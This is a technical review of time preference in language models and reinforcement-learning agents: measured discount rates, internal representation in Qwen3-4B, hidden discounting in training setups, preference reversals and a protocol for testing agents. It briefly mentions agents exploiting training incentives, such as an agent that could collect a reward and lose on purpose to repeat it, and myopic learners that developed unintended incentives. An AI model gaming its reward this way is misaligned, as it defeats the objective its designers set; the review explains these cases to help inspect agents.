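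To study risk preferences, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments. The models ranked the options fairly consistently, but the strength of a preference shifted when an option moved to another place in the list or when the researchers added a third option that was plainly worse. Such shifts change a model's choice only when it is close to indifferent. A discount curve consists entirely of indifference points, so if choices about time behave like choices about risk, the curve depends on the model's least stable answers.

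Newer models may have more consistent time preferences. *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, at interest rates from 1 to 20 per cent. It measured the interest rate at which each model switched to waiting and how reliably the model's choices followed a single threshold. At the one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet switched at a lower interest rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept to its threshold more reliably.

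### More patient or less patient than people

Studies disagree about whether language models discount more than people do. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated yearly discount rates for GPT of between 172 and 221 per cent, well above documented human rates. The estimate was higher in languages whose grammar marks the future strongly. Ross and colleagues also found steeper discounting in models than in people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite using a standard 27-question test. Their models had a discount parameter k below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013.

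In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) also found that models were more patient than people. They asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as good as $100 today, and compared the answers with those from a survey of 53 countries.

The table converts these results into the present value of $1 due in a year. The 27-question test covers only shorter delays, so its figures are extrapolations from its hyperbola.

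| Who answered | Study | Present value of $1 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* | $0.31 to $0.37 |
| Language models | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $0.39 to $0.63 |
| Language models | Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok | $0.91 to $1.00 |
| People | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $0.17 |
| Mostly countries (median) | Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok | $0.50 |

The human figures differ by a factor of three, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions and comparison group. The models in the second row look patient only because they were compared with very impatient people.

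Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok also derived a present bias σ and a yearly discount factor γ for each model. They report γ above 1 for several models, which would mean that those models value money more the later it comes. The typical answers they list do not support this. No model's typical answer was above $110 for a one-year delay or below $150 for a ten-year delay, so their formula gives a γ of at most 0.97. The middle answers across the seven models, $105 and $259, give a γ of 0.90 and a σ of 1.05. A σ above 1 is the reverse of present bias, because the first year of delay reduces the value of money by a smaller proportion than each later year does.

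The models may have arrived at those two sums by calculating compound interest at a round rate, as in a finance textbook. At 5 per cent interest, $100 grows to $105 in a year, and at 10 per cent it grows to $259 in ten years. Tak and colleagues also print Qwen3-4B's written reasoning for a choice between $20 and $30. It includes a remark that an AI cannot receive money and speculation about what the question is testing, and it ends with the choice of $30. The model has no use for money, so its answer may reflect what people usually say or what the user seems to expect.

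### Inside one model

If a preference about time governs a model's choices, some part of the network should represent it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for this representation in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning. One of their methods was activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied a single component's activity from one run into the other, and measured how much the choice changed. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the preference from a layer's activity.

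Four methods identified layers 17 to 35, and the attention component of layer 24, which moves information between positions in the text, had one of the largest effects. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2 per cent of the time. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters in the network's activity. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, this graded signal became a choice between the short-term and the long-term option.

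The study found that the choice passes through layers 17 to 35, but this region is not a separate module for time preference. It makes up more than half of the network and also does other work. In layers 19 to 31, for example, a probe could predict how reliable a chain of reasoning was with about 95 per cent accuracy.

To change the preference, the researchers added a fixed pattern of activity to one layer while the model was running. The effect was strongest at layer 22, where the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4 times. If their scores are log-odds, as that calculation implies, the share of long-term answers rose from about 54 to 80 per cent. In free text, the same intervention made the model write more about strategy, and the opposite intervention made it write more about urgent problems. A slightly stronger intervention damaged the quality of the text. Long-term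 answers became more likely, but the score can't be used to determine whether the intervention altered k, the shape of the curve, or just the model's tendency to favour long-term language.

A further test casts doubt on how much the internal signal controls the model's choices. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, with a stated deadline one to five years away that only the first payment could meet. It still picked the later payment in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by following a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

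### What a fitted curve predicts

A hyperbola fitted to a model's answers predicts preference reversals, but answers all given at one time cannot show a reversal, whether they come from a model or a person. Mazeika and colleagues always made one option available immediately in their experiment, so even predicting how the model would rank two delayed sums requires extrapolating from their data.

A language model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations gives the same distribution of answers to the same prompt in January and in June. In this respect it is more predictable than a person, who may treat an immediate choice differently next month. So if the model chooses the later of two sums when both are distant, but the sooner one when it is immediate, a researcher who offered the choice to a fresh copy each month, stating the remaining delays each time, would see the preference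 reverse.

Those fresh copies, however, would have no plan to abandon, whereas an agent working on a long task usually has its earlier decisions in its prompt. It might follow the recorded plan, as a resolute agent would, or discount again from the present and drop the plan. One-off questions about money do not test which it would do.

### The discount factor used in training

A discount factor can apply to language models during reinforcement learning, which most go through after learning to predict text. Each step is usually a token (a word or part of a word), and the main reward arrives when the answer is complete. The best-known published recipes do not discount. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports using no discount (γ = 1). Group relative policy optimisation, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, scores several answers to the same question and gives every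 token in an answer the same credit, so it has no discount factor to set. The reason for not discounting is practical, since at γ = 0.99 per token, the reward for a 1,000-token answer would have a weight of about 0.00004 at the first token.

A γ of 1 means that training does not favour early rewards within an answer. It does not show how the model will value money received next year, because training counts delays in tokens and the reward is a score for the answer. For example, in the experiment by Mazyaki and colleagues, a single sentence in the prompt moved the measured discount factor of DeepSeek-reasoner, a version of R1, across most of the possible range.

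No published study appears to have trained copies of one language model with different discount factors and then compared their time preferences. The nearest evidence concerns risk and does not involve the discount factor. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model directly on choices that matched a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched that level. Developers could probably install a discount curve the same way. This would show that training can shape a model's answers about time preference, but not that the discount factor in ordinary reinforcement learning does so.

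### Agents that have to wait

A direct test would have a language-model agent make a plan over several steps while a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one were both distant, then bring it to the point where it could take the smaller one at once. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have done this.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. The runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Each simulated minute, the agent could eat the marshmallow for a reward of 1 or wait, and it received 2 if it waited all twenty minutes. It ate at the first opportunity in 12.5 per cent of runs and at some point in 24.1 per cent.

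The small reward was available from the start, so the agent never ranked the two rewards while both were distant. In 11.6 per cent of runs it waited at first but seemed to give in and ate later, which discounting cannot explain. Under any discount function that falls with delay, if 2 in twenty minutes is worth more than 1 now, then 2 in ten minutes is too, so an agent that waited at the start had even more reason to wait later.

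Other features of the set-up explain more. The temptation came largely from the characters that the researchers wrote into most agents' prompts. The odds of eating in a given minute were 66 times higher for a "child" than for an "adult", and when the prompt specified neither an age nor a craving for sweets, nearly all agents waited to the end. The odds were also 22 per cent lower for agents that could not see what others did.

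Some agents keep to a goal for too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players work towards filling nets and can switch goals as the offers change. GPT-5 stuck to its current goal more than people did, and filled fewer nets as a result. Centaur, a model trained on records of human choices, switched more often than the task required. Neither pattern is a preference reversal, because the changing offers gave players new information. But GPT-5's persistence suggests that an agent that has recorded a plan might keep to it even when its answers to one-off questions look impatient.

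Other evidence also suggests that questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour over several steps. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* measured how much weight three models gave to other players, equality and the environment, using both standard questions and games of several rounds. Answers to the questions did not consistently predict play. The gap remained in the final round, which required no planning ahead, so weak planning alone does not explain it. The questions did not cover time preference. The same paper mentions work by Cook and colleagues (2026), who estimated discounting from a model's decisions to accept each offer or keep looking in a simulated job search. This is closer to a real task than a list of dated sums, but it would reveal a preference reversal only if the model had first stated which later offers it planned to accept.

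## Reading the discount structure from the training setup

Most of a reinforcement-learning agent's discounting is written into its code and settings, whereas researchers have to infer a language model's time preferences from its answers. An inspector who can read the code and settings can often tell, before running the agent, whether it could reverse its preferences. The discount factor, γ, is the obvious place to start, but it is not enough on its own because two agents with the same γ can weigh the same rewards differently, and an agent can change its plans even if every γ in its code is constant.

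| What to read | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The discount function and its parameters | If delay restarts at every step, only γ^t rules out reversals |
| The length of a step in real time | How many seconds or days it takes for a reward's weight to halve |
| The treatment of time limits | Whether rewards after the cut-off count |
| Whether the agent sees the clock | Without it, the agent may be unable to carry out a plan that depends on the date |
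| The next action assumed in value updates | Whether the agent's values reflect the choices it will really make |
| The rule used to act | Which values the agent acts on, how far it looks ahead and whether its weights restart |

The agent's attitude to risk belongs with these items because its choices depend on more than the discount function. In an example from *Decoupling Time and Risk*, an agent picks one of six goals that differ in distance, payoff and risk. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, it heads for the nearest goal if it is risk-neutral, the fifth if it is mildly risk-averse and the farthest if it is strongly risk-averse. An observer who ignored risk might attribute these choices to three different degrees of patience.

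### From steps to seconds

Under exponential discounting, a reward's weight halves every ln 2/(−ln γ) steps, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. How long that takes in real time depends on the length of a step. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot for which a million steps last about two hours, or roughly 7 milliseconds per step. At that rate, a γ of 0.99 halves a reward's weight in about half a second. In a shop that orders stock once a day, the same γ takes about 69 days.

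The conversion matters whenever someone changes the length of a step. If engineers run a robot's controller twice as fast and leave γ at 0.99, they halve its effective horizon in real time. To keep the old discounting, they need to increase γ to the square root of 0.99, or about 0.995.

### Time limits

Most training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. Sometimes the task ends at that point, and the agent should see how much time remains. In other cases the limit only restarts training from a fresh situation, and the update should add the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued.

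A program that cuts episodes off at a time limit adds a discount that appears nowhere in its settings if it neither shows the agent how much time is left nor counts the estimated value of future rewards at the cutoff. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent with γ = 0.99 moves around a grid in episodes of three steps, without seeing the time left. When it moves between cells that are not next to a goal, the episode ends a third of the time. The agent can't predict when this will happen, so it learns to multiply the value of the next cell by 2/3 as well as by γ. Its effective discount factor there is 0.66, which halves a reward's weight in less than two steps.

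This hidden factor also depends on the agent's behaviour. If an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the chance that the episode ends there appears to be 1/T per step. If it always leaves immediately, the chance appears to be zero.

When an agent can see the time left before a real deadline, its behaviour can change sharply near the end without any preference reversal. Suppose an agent can jump once for a reward of 1, but loses 1 at every step after the jump. Its best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. Pardo and colleagues' robot learned to do something similar, throwing itself forward as time ran out to gain a little distance. Both agents' plans are consistent because their end dates are fixed, as in Lattimore and Hutter's fixed-lifetime agent. A lookahead window that moves forward with the agent does not guarantee this consistency.

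### Settings that affect only learning

Many methods that train a policy directly have a second parameter, λ, that is easy to mistake for a discount factor. These methods estimate an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the estimate as

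A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the weights in this sum halve about every 14 steps, but they apply to the prediction errors δ, not to the rewards. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take a long path to a reward of 10 or a long path to a reward of 16. With accurate estimates and no discounting, the value is 13 before the choice and 16 just after the agent takes the better path. The first δ is therefore 3 and the later ones are 0, so the advantage is 3 whatever λ is.

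If the value estimates were all zero, the only nonzero temporal-difference error would occur when the reward arrived, and λ would work exactly like a discount factor. Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate, whereas γ below 1 introduces bias even when it is accurate. An agent may therefore favour quick rewards early in training because of λ, but the effect should fade as its value estimates improve.

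The discount factor can itself be a learning setting. Schulman and colleagues want their agent to maximise total reward without any discounting, and use γ below 1 only to make the training signal less noisy. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train with one factor, γ, although the task calls for a higher one, γₑ. For a standard value-learning update, they prove that this is equivalent to training with γₑ and adding a penalty on large values,

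[(γₑ − γ)/(2γ)] V(s)²,

after rescaling the rewards and the learning rate. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, the penalty is about 0.021V². In their experiments it helped most when data were scarce. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar benefit for an agent that learns from a small, fixed dataset, which did well when γ came down from 0.99 to around 0.95.

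When a designer lowers γ as a regulariser, the agent still acts on the lower γ. Offered a reward of 10 now or 16 ten steps later, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the 16 at 14.47 and waits. An agent with γ = 0.95 values it at 9.58 and takes the 10. Neither agent will reverse its preference, but they make different choices, so an inspector needs to know both the discount factor used in training and the intended one.

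Under a discounted objective, the policy update for a state reached at step t should be weighted by γ^t. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that most modern policy-gradient methods omit this weight for stability, and so no longer follow the gradient of the discounted return. Leaving it out does not change the best action in any state if the policy can treat every state separately. But a network that has to compromise between states will give late ones more influence than the written objective does.

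Discounting can also be hidden in the reward. Schulman and colleagues observe that a discounted task can be rewritten as an undiscounted one by making the rewards shrink with time. An agent trained with a γ of 1 may therefore still favor earlier rewards, so the inspector should check whether any reward depends on the step number.

### Two exponentials that add up to a reversal

Giving different rewards different discount factors is the easiest way to introduce non-exponential discounting by accident. Suppose an agent discounts one kind of reward at 0.99 and another at 0.9, and must choose between 8 of the first and 10 of the second, both due at the same time.

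| Steps away | 8, discounted at 0.99 | 10, discounted at 0.9 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.61 | 5.90 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.76 | 7.29 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.84 | 8.10 | 10 |
| 0 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 10 |

This is a true preference reversal, even though both discount functions are exponential and the rewards arrive at the same time. It happens because the second reward's weight grows by a tenth relative to the first's with each step.

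Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how much an agent can lose from such a reversal. At every step, the agent can play for a reward of 0.5 or work for a reward of 0.3. It discounts play at 0.5 and work at 0.9. Play is worth more today, but tomorrow's work is worth 0.27 and tomorrow's play only 0.25, so the best plan, worth 3.20, is to play once and then work forever. The next day the agent faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever. At the start it valued that at 1.00, less than any of the other plans Pitis considers. Foreseeing this would not help, because nothing the agent does today affects its options tomorrow.

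Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each objective is consistent, and the combined preference must obey the usual axioms of rational choice, stay consistent over time, and be indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is. If the first objective ranks two plans equally and the second does not, only the second can affect their combined ranking, so the combined preference must discount at the second objective's rate. By the same argument with the objectives swapped, it must also discount at the first objective's rate. Both conditions can hold only if the rates are equal. A household robot serving two people with different time preferences would face the same difficulty.

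Letting the agent remember what has happened prevents the reversal. In the example, the agent would count delay for both rewards from the first day. On the second day, it would value play at 0.25 and work at 0.27, so it would start work as planned. Moghimi and colleagues make the same fix with clock-based weights.

Designers do use separate factors in practice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards. The agent receives the game's own reward and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. It learns a separate value for each and adds them. Raising the factor for the game reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the factor for the bonus as well made it worse, so the researchers used 0.999 for the game reward and 0.99 for the bonus. They chose the factors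 for performance, and non-exponential discounting was a side effect. If the agent had to choose between a game reward of 8 and a bonus of 10 that were equally far away, it would favour the game reward at 25 steps and the bonus at 24. This example does not show that such choices arise in the game, and Burda and colleagues did not test for reversals.

### Factors that depend on the state

Some agents discount more steeply in some states than in others. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a discount factor between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state, so the weight of a reward can halve in as few as 7 steps or as many as 693. In a four-week test on a live logistics platform, the method outperformed an agent with a fixed factor.

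Once training has fixed the factors, this variation does not cause reversals. The factor multiplies the value of the next state inside the usual recursion, so a reward's weight is the product of the factors of all the states on the way to it. A low factor in one state shrinks all later rewards by the same proportion, so the ranking of later plans stays the same. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives a factor of this kind from axioms of rational choice and allows it to exceed 1 in places, provided the agent discounts in the long run. The factor may also depend on the transition from one state to the next. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) recommends that form because expressing the same task with state-based factors can require many more states.

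An agent that mixes values for several discount factors can reverse its preferences. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) trains ten sets of Q-values with factors from 0.5 to 1, and another network that assigns each set a weight in each state. The mixing happens outside the recursion. If the network gave equal weight to 0.5 and 0.998 everywhere, rewards one and two steps away would have weights of 0.749 and 0.623. The agent would then prefer a reward of 13 in two steps, worth 8.10, to a reward of 10 in one step, worth 7.49. One step later, it would take the 10, because the 13 would be worth only 9.74.

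An inspector cannot determine this agent's discounting from its settings, because the agent learns its mixing weights. Samiei and colleagues ran identical code with different random seeds. On the last of three tasks, two runs settled on a discount factor of about 0.992, one on 0.984 and one on 0.969, which correspond to effective horizons of 128, 64 and 32 steps. Most of the other runs settled on factors that performed worse. An inspector could find all ten factors by searching the code for γ, but would have to read their weights from the trained network, state by state.

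### Factors that change over time

"Time-varying discount factor" refers to two designs with opposite consequences. In the first, each step has its own factor, and the agent weights a distant reward by the product of all the factors up to its date. In the second, the agent applies its current factor to the whole future, then replaces that factor at the next step.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* gives an example of the second design. The agent can take a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start its discount factor is 0.95, so it values these at 85.7 and 89.6 and plans to wait for the 110. One step later its discount factor drops to 0.75, so the values become 56.3 and 46.4 and the agent switches to the 100.

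Under the first design, the agent would know from the start that its discount factor is 0.95 for one step and 0.75 afterwards. It would value the 100 at 53.4 and the other reward at 44.1, plan to take the 100, and keep to that plan. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this design, with factors that can also differ between transitions, and proves that at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

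The agent prefers the 110 whenever γ is above 100/110, or about 0.909, so a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 would not have changed its plan. Timing also matters. If the designers change γ between training runs and then freeze the agent, it acts throughout on what it learned under the last γ, provided it trained for long enough after the change. If γ changes in the middle of a task, the agent may abandon its earlier plans.

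### What existing documents record

The common formats for documenting AI systems leave little room for details about discounting. A model card, a short standard description of a trained model, has a place for training parameters but no specific entry for how the model discounts. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) criticises model cards for leaving out why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected from it, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. It proposes Reward Reports, which developers keep updating after release. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes six sections of a Reward Report, one of which, "Optimization Intent", covers performance measures and ways the system could fail. A discount choice would fit well there, since it determines how much the delayed effects of an action count. Regular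 updates would also suit agents whose discount factors change.

System cards, which AI companies publish with major models, focus on capabilities and safety tests and usually only outline training. For a model from 2025 or 2026, a technical report is a better source. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, states that γ = 1, explains λ separately, and sets the value after the last token of an answer to zero, which shows how the episode ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 as the usual settings for language models.

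### A short record

Developers could state the discount structure of most agents in about ten lines, as the record below does for Burda and colleagues' agent. Their figures for training steps and game frames imply that each step covers four frames, or a fifteenth of a second on a console running at 60 frames per second.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discount functions | 0.999^t for the game reward, 0.99^t for the novelty bonus; the agent adds the two values |
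| Real time for a weight to halve | 46 seconds for the game reward, 4.6 seconds for the bonus |
| End of an episode | "Game over" ends the game-reward return, but the bonus return carries on into the next game |
| Clock | The agent sees the game's images and no step counter |
| Delay counted from | The present step |
| Next action in value updates | The current policy's own action, for both values |
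| Rule for acting | A policy network trained on the combined value |
| Intended objective, if different | A high game score; the bonus is there only to encourage exploration |
| Changes during training | Both factors stay fixed, but the program rescales the bonus and it shrinks as states become familiar |
| Are reversals possible? | Yes, between game rewards and bonuses |

The entry on episodes is easy to overlook. Burda and colleagues found that the agent explored more when the bonus return continued past "game over". They ended the game-reward return there, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, lose on purpose and repeat. Losing therefore cuts off future game rewards but not future bonuses, which affects the agent's choices in dangerous places as much as the discount factors do.

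The entry on value updates limits what the last line implies. Both values describe the policy the agent actually follows, as under the shared rule for hyperbolic learners. If the agent tends to pursue a nearby bonus, its values from farther away already account for this tendency. The agent may therefore avoid a situation in which its ranking would change, and never visibly abandon a plan.

### What the record cannot show

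A training record describes what was rewarded, but the trained policy may behave differently. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners with γ = 0, which should maximize only the immediate reward. Each learner played a prisoner's dilemma in which its own previous action served as the other player's move. Defecting gave a higher immediate reward, while cooperating raised only the reward at the next step, so a learner with γ = 0 should always defect, but some learned to cooperate.

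One cause was population-based training, a method that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Selection depends on how well agents have done after many steps, so it favours those that cooperate with their future selves, even though γ is 0 in every agent's own updates. Ordinary Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without this selection. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

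An inspector should therefore also note any process that selects among agents and the number of steps over which it judges them. Even a designer who picks the best of several finished agents by their long-run score applies a horizon that the agents' own γ does not reflect.

A larger γ also doesn't always make an agent choose the option with later rewards. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 therefore both choose the immediate 10. At γ = 0.1 the agent puts little value on the 50, while at γ = 0.9 it gives almost as much weight to the loss that follows.

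## Testing a trained agent for reversals and recovering its discounting

A record of an agent's settings shows which preference reversals its design allows, but the trained agent may behave differently, so an inspector also needs to test it. For a basic test, it is enough to offer the agent the choice between 10 and 16 at more than one date.

### The same rewards at two dates

The test offers an agent a choice between a reward of 10 after D steps and a reward of 16 after D + 1 steps. Two hyperbolic agents with k = 1, a naive one that counts delay from the present and a resolute one that counts it from the start, make the same choices at step 0. When D = 0, both take the 10 because the discounted values are 10 and 8. When D = 5, both take the 16 because the discounted values are 1.67 and 2.29.

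They differ only at step 5 with D = 0, when the rewards they ranked in advance come within reach. The naive agent now compares 10 with 8 and takes the 10, while the resolute agent still compares 1.67 with 2.29 and takes the 16. Because their weights are the same at step 0, no set of questions asked at that step can tell them apart.

The table adds four more agents. In the second column of answers, the choice at step 0 is binding. The last column lists which of the three properties defined by Halevy each agent has.

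| Agent | Step 0, D = 0 | Step 0, D = 5 | Step 5, D = 0 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, hyperbolic | 10 | 16 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| Sophisticated, hyperbolic | 10 | 16 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| Resolute, hyperbolic | 10 | 16 | 16 | Time consistency only |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 16 | 16 | 16 | All three |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All three |
| Exponential, γ falls from 0.95 to 0.5 after step 0 | 16 | 16 | 10 | Stationarity only |

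Stationarity concerns the first and second answers, time invariance the first and third, and time consistency the second and third. A test at one date therefore measures only stationarity. It would flag the resolute agent, which never reverses, and miss the agent in the last row, which does.

Millner (2018) points out that time consistency does not require time invariance. The resolute agent, for example, is time-consistent but not time-invariant. The philosopher Schwarz makes a similar point in a blog post, using preferences about having wine on day 10 that violate stationarity even though the person's present and future selves agree about them.

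Sometimes an inspector can establish time invariance without waiting. An agent with frozen weights, no memory of earlier steps and no information about the time, like the language model without memory discussed earlier, must treat the same choice the same way at every step. If such an agent violates stationarity, it also violates time consistency. The inspector can then predict a reversal from a test at one date, but only because they have also read the code.

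### A test protocol

1. Build a small task in which the agent can collect 10 after D steps or 16 after D + 1 steps. Use the same kind of reward for both.
2. Vary D and the step at which the agent chooses, independently of each other.
3. At step 0, make one copy of the agent choose irrevocably between the rewards due at steps 5 and 6. This choice reveals its advance ranking.
4. Let a second copy reach step 5 and choose freely.
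5. At step 0, offer a third copy the chance to give up 0.3 of immediate reward to remove the 10 from the later choice.
6. Repeat every trial, and run agents with exponential discounting through the same trials.
7. Mix in choices that have an obvious answer under any ordinary discount function.

The naive and sophisticated agents both take the 10 at time step 5, so the fifth step of the test tells them apart by offering to commit the agent to the 16. At time step 0, a sophisticated agent with k = 1 values this commitment at 2.29 − 1.67 = 0.62, the discounted value of the 16 minus that of the 10, so it accepts. The naive and resolute agents refuse because they expect to take the 16 anyway.

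An inspector can copy a trained agent from a single saved state and let each copy face only the advance choice or only the later one. This solves a problem that Halevy could not avoid with students. If both choices pay out, a person may answer them differently just to spread the money over two dates. If a coin toss decides which one counts, a person can hedge by giving the same answer twice. If the experimenter does not mention the second choice in advance, the first instructions are close to misleading. Halevy used the coin toss in the main experiment and the undisclosed second choice in a follow-up.

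Halevy also hid the students' earlier answers from them, in case they repeated those answers to look consistent. A student who remembered an answer and stuck to it would still count as time-consistent, because the definition concerns only choices, not the reasons for them. A language-model agent that sticks to a plan recorded in its prompt would also count as time-consistent. The inspector should run the agent with and without the plan to see whether its consistency depends on being able to read it.

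Two details of the set-up can ruin the test, and the first is the agent's step counter. If the inspector creates the step 5 trial by restarting the environment with D = 0, the counter returns to zero. The resolute agent then takes the 10 and appears to have reversed. To prevent this, the inspector has to run the agent through the five steps or set its counter to 5.

The length of a trial can also produce a reversal in an agent that does not discount. Suppose the next trial starts one step after the reward arrives. A trial then lasts D + 1 steps if the agent takes the 10 and D + 2 steps if it takes the 16, so the average reward per step is 10/(D + 1) or 16/(D + 2). These are the hyperbolic values for k = 1. An agent that maximises its average reward without discounting would therefore take the 10 throughout a run of trials with D = 0 and the 16 throughout a run with D = 5. Ainslie and Herrnstein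 avoided this with their pigeons by making every trial last 60 seconds, and an inspector should likewise pad the shorter trials.

### Noise, search errors and unfamiliar situations

Many agents choose partly at random. In a common model, Boltzmann or softmax choice, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a larger β means less noise. With two actions, the logarithm of the odds is β times the difference between their values. Discounting shrinks that difference as both rewards move further into the future, so a noisy agent chooses more randomly between distant rewards than between near ones.

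This can look like a reversal. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 ranks the 10 above the 16 at every distance. With β = 1, it takes the 16 in 12 per cent of trials at D = 0 and in 48 per cent at D = 5. If the inspector pairs advance choices with later ones at random, 43 per cent of the pairs switch from the 16 to the 10 and 6 per cent switch the other way. Read and colleagues could compare the numbers of switches in the two directions because neither direction dominated, but here one does, even though the agent's ranking never changes.

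A better criterion is whether the agent takes the 16 in more than half of the advance trials and in less than half of the later ones. The noisy exponential agent never passes one half. An agent that takes the 16 in 90 per cent of trials will usually show a clear majority within a dozen trials, but one that takes it in 60 per cent needs about 200. Repeating trials adds nothing if the agent and the task are both deterministic, and it can't show whether another training run of the same code would produce the same behaviour. The inspector has to test several trained agents to find that out.

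The exponential controls should differ from the tested agent only in their discount function. Two values of γ are useful when k = 1. A control with γ = 0.5 matches the hyperbolic weight on a reward one step away and should take the 10 in every trial. A control with γ = 6/7, or about 0.857, matches the ratio of the hyperbolic agent's step-0 weights on rewards due at steps 6 and 5, and should always take the 16. If either control changes its choice, something other than the discount function is responsible.

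In planning agents, the likely cause of a false reversal is the search. Lamont and colleagues' planner appeared to procrastinate at a value of k for which an exact planner would have started at once. The test task is small enough for the inspector to work out the exact values by hand and compare them with the search's estimates. The inspector can also raise the number of simulated futures, because a reversal that comes from discounting will remain when the search improves.

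An agent may also have met nothing like the test during training, so its values for the two options could be close to arbitrary. The choices with an obvious answer help detect this. Any agent that discounts by date should take 16 over 10 when both arrive at the same step. If its weights fall with delay, it should also take 10 sooner over 10 later. An agent that gets these wrong hasn't learned enough about the task for its other answers to be informative. Further training on the task would improve its values but also change the agent, so the inspector would learn more about the design than about the original agent they set out to test.

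### Indifference points at three delays

To recover the discount function, the inspector can find the indifference point, the immediate reward that the agent treats as equal to a reward of 16 received after t steps. Halving the range from 0 to 16 eight times locates this point to within about 0.06. Dividing it by 16 gives the weight d(t).

Distinguishing exponential, hyperbolic and present-biased discounting requires indifference points at three delays. An indifference point of 8 at a delay of one step fits an exponential with γ = 0.5 and a hyperbola with k = 1 equally well. A second delay separates those two, but a present-biased function has two parameters and can fit any two plausible points.

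| Agent | 16 after 1 step | 16 after 2 steps | 16 after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 8 | 5.33 | 3.20 |
| Present-biased, σ = 0.75, γ = 0.667 | 8 | 5.33 | 2.37 |
| Clock-based hyperbolic, k = 1, tested at step 5 | 13.71 | 12 | 9.60 |

Dividing 16 by each indifference point makes the difference easy to see. The results for the hyperbolic agent are 2, 3 and 5, which rise by 1 with each step of delay. The results for the exponential agent are 2, 4 and 16, which double with each step.

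At step 0, the clock-based agent gives the same answers as the ordinary hyperbolic one. At step 5, its answers fit a hyperbola with k = 1/6. An inspector who measured it at only one of these steps would conclude that it discounts hyperbolically by delay. Measuring at both steps shows that k falls, as expected of a clock-based discounter.

At least one test delay should be close to the longest the agent will face in use. Otherwise the inspector could miss the exponential tail of an agent that approximates a hyperbola with a finite set of exponential learners.

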